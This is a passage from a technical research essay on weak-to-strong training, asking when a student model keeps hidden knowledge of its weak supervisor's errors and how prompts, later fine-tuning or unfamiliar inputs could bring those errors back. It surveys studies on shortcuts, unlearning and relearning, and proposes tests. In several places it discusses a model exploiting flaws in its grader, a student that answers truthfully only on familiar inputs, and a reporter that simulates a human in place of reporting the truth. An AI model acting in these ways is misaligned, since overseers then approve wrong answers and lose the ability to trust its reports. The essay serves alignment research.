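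The experiment shows that weak labels in a prompt can lower accuracy, but not that they bring out existing knowledge of the supervisor, because these models had not been trained on the supervisor's labels. Five examples also reveal little about a supervisor. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a random set of five contains one error on average, and about a third of sets contain none.

A student that already knows its supervisor might need only a few errors to recognise it. Suppose the student starts with odds of 999 to 1 that a prompt calls for the truth and not for the supervisor's labels, and allows a 5% chance that any label departs from whichever rule applies. An example the supervisor got right fits both rules equally well and leaves the odds unchanged. Each error divides the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19:

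| Supervisor errors in the prompt | Odds, truth to supervisor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 |
| 1 | 53 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 6.9 |

After three errors, the student would switch to its supervisor's answers. Only about 6% of random five-example prompts contain that many, but a prompt with 15 examples contains three on average. Real students may not behave this way, and a model with no information about the supervisor could treat the same errors as noise. A test should therefore give the same examples to a control student and compare how often the two students repeat the supervisor's errors on new questions. It should also include prompts with random errors, since any wrong labels might lower accuracy.

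### When access on request is useful

The ability to predict a supervisor's mistakes is not in itself a fault. If a student can tell that a reviewer will misread one step of a correct proof, it can explain that step more carefully. The student can also help find bad labels. If the toy student compared its own answers with its predictions of the supervisor's labels, the two would differ on exactly the 200 questions that the supervisor got wrong.

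*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a related case for keeping some of this knowledge. Its method labels the training prompts with descriptions of how the answers will be evaluated, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour its developers want. Inoculation instead tries to separate the two. The paper's two experiments are small proofs of concept and do not establish which approach works better.

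Knowledge of its supervisor would also help a student find wrong answers that the supervisor will approve, much as the model that Dietz and colleagues studied exploited the flaws in its grader. It therefore matters whether the student gives the supervisor's answer only when someone asks for it.

| Prompt | Is it a fault to give the supervisor's wrong answer? |
|---|---|
| "What would this grader answer?" | No |
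| "Explain to this grader where it went wrong." | No, if the student identifies it as an error |
| "Is this true? A grader will check your answer." | Yes |
| "Is this true?", in the format of the training data | Yes |
| "Is this true? I think it is.", where the user shares the supervisor's error | Yes |
| Five examples with the supervisor's labels, then a new question | It depends on what the user wants |

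The last prompt is ambiguous because the examples may define the task. A user who wants more labels in the supervisor's style should get the supervisor's errors too, but one who wants correct labels and hasn't noticed the errors should not. It would therefore help if the student flagged the labels it classifies as wrong.

To test for these faults, researchers could ask the student the 200 questions the supervisor got wrong under each prompt and count how often it changes from the right answer to the supervisor's. The control student should get the same prompts, because some of them might mislead any model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a similar check. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, prompts such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode" gave the same rate of misbehaviour as the default prompt, so the later difference between them came from the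 fine-tuning. If the student changes none of its 200 answers under a given prompt, the 1.5% limit from the intervention tests applies to that prompt. It does not apply to untested prompts, which could include ones few people would have thought to try, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

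## When can later fine-tuning put unused supervisor knowledge to use?

Unlike a new prompt, fine-tuning changes a student's weights, so it can change which information the readout relies on. Developers often train a model again after its first task, for example by fine-tuning it on new questions or by turning it into a reward model, which replaces the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. A student that ignored its supervisor's errors after the first round of training might repeat them after the second, even if none of the new labels are wrong.

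### A new readout on ambiguous questions

Suppose the toy student's activations are *t* and *cs*, where *c* is the strength of the supervisor's label relative to the truth. Without noise, a linear probe can read *s* perfectly whenever *c* is above 0, so we can't tell how large *c* is from the probe's accuracy.

A developer discards the student's readout and fits a new one on the 800 questions that the supervisor got right. Every label is correct, but the labels are ambiguous because *t* and *s* agree on all 800 questions. Answering truthfully fits the labels perfectly, and so does copying the supervisor. A linear readout with weights *w<sub>t</sub>* and *w<sub>s</sub>* fits them whenever

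$$w_t + c\,w_s = 1$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{1+c^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{c}{1+c^2}$$

On the other 200 questions, *s* is the opposite of *t*, so the new readout gives

$$w_t\,t + w_s\,c\,s = t\,\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

| Strength *c* | Weight on *t* | Weight on *cs* | Output where the supervisor errs | Answer |
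|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6*t* | True |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A guess |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6*t* | The supervisor's |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8*t* | The supervisor's |

When *c* is above 1, the student repeats all 200 of its supervisor's errors after training on 800 correct labels. Small weights fit the labels best by relying on the larger of the two numbers, which here is the supervisor's label.

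If the developer keeps the old readout, which has a weight of 1 on *t* and 0 on *cs*, the same data change nothing. The readout already outputs every label exactly, so the error and its gradient are both 0, however large *c* is.

This protection is weaker with cross-entropy, which never quite reaches 0, so each training step adds a little weight to both numbers. At *c* = 2, a student that starts with its old readout switches to its supervisor's answers once its score on the 800 questions has grown by a factor of 8/3. A student that starts with a score of 1 (73% confidence) switches at 2.67 (94% confidence), which it reaches quickly. A student that starts with a score of 5 (99.3% confidence) has to reach 13.3, which takes about 46,000 times as long at the same learning rate. Keeping the old readout therefore protects well only if its confidence is already high.

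The new labels matter as much as the starting point. The table shows the student's eventual answers on the 200 disputed questions when *c* is 2 and training uses squared error.

| Later training data | New readout | Old readout |
|---|---|---|
| 800 questions the supervisor got right, correct labels | The supervisor's answers | True answers |
| All 1,000 questions, correct labels | True answers | True answers |
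| All 1,000 questions, the supervisor's labels | The supervisor's answers | The supervisor's answers |

In principle, correcting the label on a single question the supervisor got wrong is enough to make the new readout truthful, because only a readout that ignores *s* then fits every label. But gradient descent learns this slowly if such questions are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, it separates *t* from *s* about 150 times more slowly than it fits the labels on which *t* and *s* agree.

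A careful developer could produce ambiguous data by accident. Keeping only questions that several labellers agree on, or that a person can check easily, would remove many of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

### Fine-tuned models rely on what is easy to extract

In a real model, fine-tuning usually changes the activations as well as the readout, so the strength of a property is harder to define. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used ease of extraction instead. They measured it by description length, as Voita and Titov do for probes, but they updated the whole model when training their classifiers. Their measure therefore reflects how readily fine-tuning picks up a property, which may differ from how well a probe reads it from fixed activations.

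Each of their tasks had a target property that always determined the correct label and a shortcut that usually accompanied it. They started with training examples that had both properties or neither, so either property could explain the labels. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of these examples with counterexamples, which had the shortcut but not the target. In weak-to-strong training, the closest equivalent of a counterexample is an example that the supervisor mislabeled and whose label was then corrected.

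In the first experiment, small networks classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether a sequence contained a 2. When the correct rule was whether it contained a 1, about equally easy to detect, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to eliminate errors. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the shortcut even with a large share of counterexamples. The matching rule took about 398,000 bits to transmit, compared with about 370 for its shortcut.

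The second experiment used 20 pairs of properties in English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the subject agreed with its verb, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to learn the correct rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models learned the correct rule even if the two always coincided in training. This resembles the toy student with *c* below 1.

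This evidence is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues suggest testing for a causal link by making a property easier to extract before fine-tuning. The models they studied are also much smaller than current ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar tendency in reinforcement learning.

More pretraining may help by making the intended property easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words. It distinguishes learning to represent grammatical properties from learning to prefer them over surface patterns, and found that RoBERTa acquired this preference only "eventually". A student with more pretraining might likewise favour the truth when its labels are ambiguous, but its supervisor's errors might also become easier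 to extract.

Training a student not to copy its supervisor could make the supervisor's label easier to extract from the student's representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) studied methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts, such as word overlap between two sentences, and found that they made the shortcuts easier to extract. If a penalty on copying did the same to the supervisor's label, the student's answers would improve, but so would the chance that a new readout uses the label.

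### Retraining only the last layer

The toy calculation changes the readout and leaves the activations fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did the same with image and language models in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their main image task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The background matched the type of bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a network could do well by recognising water or land.

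They trained each model normally, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which the shortcut did not predict the label. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
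| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Social groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Fine-tuning changed how the readout uses the activations but not the activations themselves, so any probe would give the same results before and after. The small drop in average accuracy is expected, because the shortcut helps on most examples.

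They also trained a network on bird images whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 94% right on its worst group, close to the 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, although the background often determined its answer.

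Kirichenko and colleagues were trying to move models away from a shortcut, whereas the concern about a student is that new training could move it towards one. They found similar results when they reversed the roles and trained networks to identify the background. This suggests that networks learn both properties whichever one the labels are meant to teach, but they did not test whether new labels can push a truthful model towards its supervisor's errors.

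Retraining only the last layer can also change a model's behavior much less than retraining the whole network. An image model trained on ordinary photographs classified objects by shape in only 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. A student that passes a test with a new last layer could therefore still change its answers when a developer fine-tunes every layer.

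### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Fine-tuning can also suppress an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. The letter was usually *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* and add one.

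Models that had rarely counted *b* before fine-tuning appeared to infer the number of *b*'s from the number of *a*'s. They counted *b* well only when the relationship between the two held, and a linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from their activations. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their ability to count *a*. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

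Their second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them not to, and then trained them to write twists again. This is called a relearning test, and it measures how quickly training brings back an ability. As a control, they trained another model on stories without twists and then trained it to write twists for the first time. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist. The first two rows show results at two learning rates for a method that combines removing twists from the data with randomisation.

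| Model | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Four models treated in other ways | 31–69% | 81–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps of relearning, all six treated models wrote twists more often than the control. Four of them already did so before relearning started, so part of their lead reflects incomplete suppression. The models in the first two rows give a fairer comparison because they started level with the control. They were ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each may come from as few as 16 stories. If so,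 the gap between 44% and 31% is only two stories.

Without the control, a rise from 12% to 56% in 30 steps might only show that twists are easy to learn.

### Relearning without repeating the answers

A model can learn a fact from the retraining data instead of recovering it from its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this by using unrelated facts, such as the years of different events. They apply a method meant to make the model forget all of the facts, then retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. Since the retraining facts don't help anyone guess the others, any accuracy gained on the test facts must come from information that was still in the weights.

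They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One method makes the model's original statements of the facts less likely, one disrupts its activations on the relevant prompts, and one trains it on wrong answers. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for measurement. Their score is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

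For facts the model had learned in pretraining, including dates and hazardous knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. So most of the information survived, even though the first two methods greatly lowered the model's accuracy before retraining.

The result was different for random birthdays of made-up people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for the method that disrupts activations, but below 35% for the other two. Even those low rates overstate how much knowledge survived, because they do not correct for guessing on four-option questions. A control model that never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the control's recovery rate would be close to 35% too.

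The birthdays are the closer comparison because a student also learns about its supervisor through fine-tuning. They suggest that supervisor knowledge could be easier to remove than what a model learned in pretraining. However, the birthdays are a single dataset of unrelated facts, and a supervisor's mistakes usually follow patterns.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge known to be present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. The first half still held the birthdays because the second round of training did not change it, but accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, because restoring access to some facts would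 then not help with the rest.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) show in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that a model's accuracy before relearning can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. They tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from two language models. Most erasure methods edit MLP layers. Their method, EMBER, also edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words before the first layer. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. The relearning test fine-tunes the model on a few paragraphs about the concept, then asks four-option questions about it. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 84.4% before any erasure.

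| Erasure method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts activations | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP, which suppresses selected features | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| Matrix factorisation of MLP layers and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU reduced accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing, with or without EMBER, but accuracy after relearning differed by 23 points between the two versions. A test based only on answers would have missed this difference. The results suggest that an edit to a student's later layers could leave supervisor knowledge in its embeddings. But the relearning paragraphs contain information about the concept, so some of the recovered accuracy could be new learning. Training a model that never knew the concept on the same paragraphs would provide a baseline for new learning.

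### Recovery from unrelated training

Later training can restore erased information even if the training data does not include it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks small enough that their rules can be read from the weights. Each network detects whether an input satisfies any of several clauses, each requiring a particular set of variables to be true. The researchers made the network stop recognising one clause, then fine-tuned it for up to 60 steps (also called epochs in the paper). They counted a clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

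Two of the three methods edit the existing network. Gradient ascent trains it to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then changes the original network's weights in the opposite direction. The third method trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on everything except the erased clause.

| Method | Recovered from other clauses only | Recovered from all clauses | Recovered from the erased clause only |
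|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| New network | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The new network is a control because it never learned the erased clause. It did not recover that clause from the other clauses, so the other two networks' recovery must have depended on what remained in their weights. Recovery from the other clauses was more common when clauses shared variables, at 83% for gradient ascent, 100% for the task vector and 6% for the new network.

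Erasure had barely changed the edited networks' weights, and fine-tuning on other clauses mostly reversed that change. After task-vector erasure, over 95% of the length of the average weight change from fine-tuning lay along the line between the erased and original weights. A random change would average about 30% to 40% for clauses of this size. Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift does not explain the recovery well, but leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

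This suggests that a developer should be cautious if a penalty stops a student from copying its supervisor but changes the student's weights very little, because fine-tuning on unrelated questions might reverse the change. A student that never relied on its supervisor's errors has no such change to reverse, so knowing how a student came to ignore those errors could help predict how stable its answers are.

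### Separating recovery from new learning

Deeb and Roger's test works because its facts are independent of each other, but a supervisor's errors are usually related. If a supervisor is wrong about one historical period, a student can learn the pattern from a few examples and apply it to the rest, even if it had no information about the supervisor before fine-tuning. A relearning test then has to compare how quickly the student and a control student learn the pattern.

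Both students should train to predict the supervisor's labels on the balanced set of 400 questions from the intervention tests. If they trained only on the supervisor's errors, a control student could score 100% by learning to give the opposite of the true answer.

Researchers can train both students on increasing numbers of these questions, test them on the others, and record how many each student needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The share of examples saved is

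$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

Here *n*<sub>treated</sub> is the number of examples the student needs after the penalty or erasure, and *n*<sub>control</sub> is the number the control student needs. If the treated student reaches 80% accuracy with 20 examples and the control needs 160, the saving is 87.5%, which is strong evidence that the treated student retained something useful. If both need 160, there is no sign of retained knowledge that this kind of training can use.

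If the treated student needs more examples than the control, it may have lost knowledge, but the treatment may also have made it harder to train. Deeb and Roger cite methods designed to slow fine-tuning. They tried many training settings on a model treated with one of these methods and recovered the hidden information. Researchers should therefore choose the best learning rate separately for each student. They can also teach both students the labels of a different weak model. If the treated student learns those labels more slowly too, the treatment has probably slowed its learning in general.

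The two students should start with similar accuracy at predicting the supervisor's labels, because a head start would exaggerate the saving, as it did for some of the story-writing models. A third student, trained on the same weak labels but without the penalty or erasure, shows how large a saving to expect if the treatment removed nothing. The comparison also needs several training runs because the sample is small. With 200 questions each for training and testing, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points.

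A large saving shows what training on the supervisor's labels could bring back, but most later fine-tuning will use other labels. To measure the risk from a particular fine-tuning run, researchers can train the treated student and the control on the data the developer plans to use, with the same choice of old or new readout. They can then count how many of the 200 errors each student starts to repeat.

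## When does unused supervisor knowledge matter on unfamiliar inputs?

A student can truthfully answer every question that resembles its training questions and still give its supervisor's answers to unfamiliar ones. This can happen without a new prompt or further fine-tuning, because the question itself can determine which information the student uses.

The toy student that answers by the sign of *t* + *s*/2 gets every familiar question right. On a subject it knows less well, its activations might represent the truth at only a fraction of the usual strength, say 0.4. When the supervisor is wrong, *s* = −*t*, so the score is 0.4*t* − 0.5*t* = −0.1*t* and the student repeats the error. Measuring the score on familiar questions, and not just the answer, can detect this risk.

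A student could instead contain a switch, like the one prompts can operate, that makes it read *t* on questions that resemble its training data and *s* on others. Flipping *s* on familiar questions would change neither the answer nor the score, so measuring its outputs on those questions cannot distinguish it from a student that never uses *s*.

### Reporters that mix translation and simulation

The organisers of the 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge describe how training could produce such a mixture. They considered a proposal to build a complex predictor through a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last and each with its own reporter. For a very simple predictor, direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to remain a translator, but a larger one to become a human simulator.

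Their counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor might first track individual cells and later gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. A translator for cells cannot read what the predictor stores as gliders, so the reporter needs a new part. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, training may add a simulator instead of a second translator. The organisers think the reporter will probably translate some knowledge directly and simulate a human for the rest, depending on how the predictor represents that knowledge.

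Nobody has observed this in a real student, and the argument assumes that simulation is much simpler than translation. But if the argument is right, a student could give a truthful answer to one question and a simulated answer to another on the same topic, with no difference between the questions that a person would notice. Comparing activations, as Kwon and colleagues did for prompts, may therefore be a better way to find unfamiliar inputs than comparing topics or wording.

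### What 1,000 familiar questions can rule out

The earlier limit of about 0.3% for an intervention that changes none of 1,000 answers applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test questions.

Suppose one kind of question makes up a small share *ε* of the test distribution but 20% of the questions the student gets later. In the worst case, every affected input is of that kind. Then up to 0.003/*ε* of its questions, capped at 100%, could be affected without exceeding the 0.3% limit.

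| Share of the test distribution | Highest affected share of this kind | Highest affected share of all later questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 100% | About 20% |
| 0% | 100% | About 20% |

More generally, if no kind of input is more than *R* times as common later as in the test distribution, the limit for later inputs is 0.3% times *R*. If some later inputs never occur in the test distribution, no such *R* exists, and the test sets no limit for them.

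Testing more familiar questions would lower the 0.3% limit, but the limit still wouldn't cover inputs that are absent from the distribution. Testing 1,000 questions of the unusual kind separately would set a 0.3% limit for that kind, although a null result could have other causes, such as compensation elsewhere in the network. However, researchers can do this only for kinds of input they have thought of.

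### When the mix of groups changes

Some of a supervisor's errors depend on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows, which people usually photograph in pastures, from camels, which they usually photograph in deserts. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures form a minority group. Liu and colleagues study how a student's errors depend on the size of this group in three datasets:

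- *η<sub>ℓ</sub>* is its share of the labelled data that trains the supervisor.
- *η<sub>u</sub>* is its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student.
- *η<sub>t</sub>* is its share of the test data.

In their theory, both models learn linear readouts on fixed features and could represent the right answer perfectly. The supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. If the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the group in unrelated ways, their expected squared errors are proportional to

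$$\text{supervisor: } p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here *p* is one plus the number of group features the supervisor uses, and *m* measures how far apart the groups are in those features. The student can't represent these features, so it learns only the average effect of the errors tied to them. Those errors average to zero when the student's data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. With any other mix, they don't fully cancel, and the student learns the remaining error as if it were part of the task.

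The table shows this calculation for *p* = 2, *m* = 20 and a test set in which half the examples come from the minority group.

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

With shares of 40% and 10%, the student does worse than its supervisor, no matter how many weak labels it gets. When the supervisor was trained on 10% minority examples, the student also inherits much more error from balanced data than from data with the same imbalance.

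If a student's group features overlap with its supervisor's, the student inherits the supervisor's errors along those features too. When both were trained on the same mix of groups, the extra error on a new mix grows with (*η<sub>t</sub>* − *η<sub>u</sub>*)², the squared difference between the test and training mixes. This extra error is zero when the test data has the training mix, so a test on familiar data understates how much the student has inherited.

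Experiments on four image datasets agree with the theory. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image models, froze them and trained only their readouts. When the supervisor's and student's training data were equally imbalanced, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets, averaged over model pairs. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, students gained more if their own data was balanced too. Because the models were frozen, this is a case of students using supervisor errors, not of unused knowledge in the activations.

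The proposed remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a modified loss:

$$L = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p<sub>y</sub><sup>q</sup>*. With *q* = 0.5, a label the student gives a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, and a label it gives a probability of 0.01 keeps 10%.

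This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair and data. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the datasets, and it was 21% for the worst group in one bird dataset. The method has the advantage of not needing group labels. But when the supervisor was biased and the student's data balanced, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples, and that selection removed a larger share of the minority group. So the method works partly by avoiding inputs unfamiliar to the supervisor, which improves the readout but leaves the student with less training on those inputs.

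### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike anything it trained on, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways, and trained and tested a student on each type of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types.

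Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors, whose accuracy varies more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one as training continues. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN outperformed the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on preferences. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to show which one that was.

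That success can't be guaranteed. For the two worlds described earlier, where the supervisors make the same predictions but the truth differs, Li and Cai prove that any method without correct labels has at least a 50% chance, in one of the worlds, of misjudging whether a student beats its supervisor. They also show that choosing the best weights for *m* supervisors depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, which a modest number of correct labels may be enough to estimate. But their analysis assumes those labels come from the same distribution as the unlabelled data, so correct labels on familiar questions would not substitute for labels on unfamiliar ones.

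*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses labelled questions from one multiple-choice benchmark to train a small network that predicts, from the supervisor's activations, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The network is then used to select weak labels on five other benchmarks. It separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 0.92, and 98% of the labels it kept were correct. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the largest student in each of two model families.

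| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

This is also a practical test of the ambiguous training data from the toy fine-tuning example. When nearly all the selected labels are correct, answering truthfully and copying the supervisor fit the training data almost equally well. A student that had learned to copy would score about as badly as its supervisor on the test questions. But these students did about as well as students trained on correct labels, so the truth must have been much easier for them to use than the supervisor's answers.

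The trust network worked on new benchmarks in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs the supervisor's activations, which are not available for a human supervisor.

A supervisor's pattern of errors may change as well. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test weak-supervision methods when the process that produces the labels changes along with the inputs. Such a change makes it harder to detect that a student is falling back on its model of the supervisor, because the student would repeat the kind of error it learned from the training labels even if the supervisor now makes different ones. Comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's labels on the new inputs could therefore miss the problem.

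### Do causal features predict behaviour on new inputs?

If the features a model uses on familiar inputs also determine its answers on new ones, a null result on familiar inputs is more reassuring. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide some evidence that they do. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. They then changed the prompts without changing the substance of the right answers, such as by adding typos or switching to another language. The model's accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the sentences.

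All the probes are linear and trained to predict correctness, but they use activations from different locations. The causal locations are those where swapping activations changes the answer in the way a simple algorithm for the task predicts. The table averages the probes' AUROC scores over the five original tests and the ten changed ones.

| What predicts correctness | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
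|---|---|---|
| Probe on causal locations | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on activations outside the causal variable | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| The model's confidence in its first words | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The probes on the last word and on the causal locations gave almost identical results on the multiple-choice and instruction tasks. On the other three tasks, their average scores were close for the original prompts (0.89 for the last word and 0.92 for the causal locations) but further apart for the changed ones (0.70 and 0.81), so accuracy on familiar prompts would have been a poor way to choose between them.

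Another method, counterfactual simulation, tests the mechanism directly by copying the activations that encode a causal variable from the new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model is probably still computing the variable properly, so its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be correct. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten changed tests. When the names came from another language, it had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.607 for the probe on the last word.

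In three of the ten changed tests, however, the probe on activations outside the causal variable beat the one on causal locations, by 0.749 to 0.665 in the clearest case. Huang and colleagues also found that some early features with strong causal effects predict correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

These results suggest that even if a probe can still read *s* from a student's activations on unfamiliar questions, this is weak evidence that the student will start to repeat its supervisor's errors. Testing whether the student still answers by *t* would be more informative. Researchers could copy the activations that encode *t* from an unfamiliar question into a familiar one and see whether the answer changes as expected. If it doesn't, something other than *t* may be determining the answer to the unfamiliar question, and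 flipping *s* on that question would test whether the supervisor's label is responsible.

Huang and colleagues' study does not establish that unused features stay unused. It predicts whether a model's answers are right but not which wrong answer the model will give, and the changed prompts still pose the same tasks. Huang and colleagues expect features that a model uses only for specific inputs to become unreliable when the inputs change. That would apply to *t* in a student that answers truthfully only on familiar questions.

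### Where nobody can check the answers

Moderate evidence suggests that a supervisor feature with no effect on familiar questions will also have no effect on similar new ones. Many models keep using the same mechanism when the wording or the benchmark changes, and students trained on mostly correct labels can remain accurate where their supervisors make mistakes. The evidence is much weaker for questions the supervisor cannot check, which are the reason for studying weak-to-strong training.

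Those questions are likely to be harder than the ones people can check, and success on easy questions doesn't reliably predict success on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that versions of Qwen2.5 14B trained only on easier questions failed to generalise to harder ones. On one benchmark, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on easy ones. Models can fail in these ways without copying a supervisor. But if a student's grasp of the truth weakens on hard questions, as when *a* falls to 0.4 in the toy example, any weight on *s* matters more.

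*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other prominent features interfere with attempts to extract the truth from a model. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers chose one solution at random and either added extra punctuation to it or had a character in the prompt agree with it. The methods included a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and several that use no labels. Performance fell most when the added feature was most prominent to the model. On political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true.

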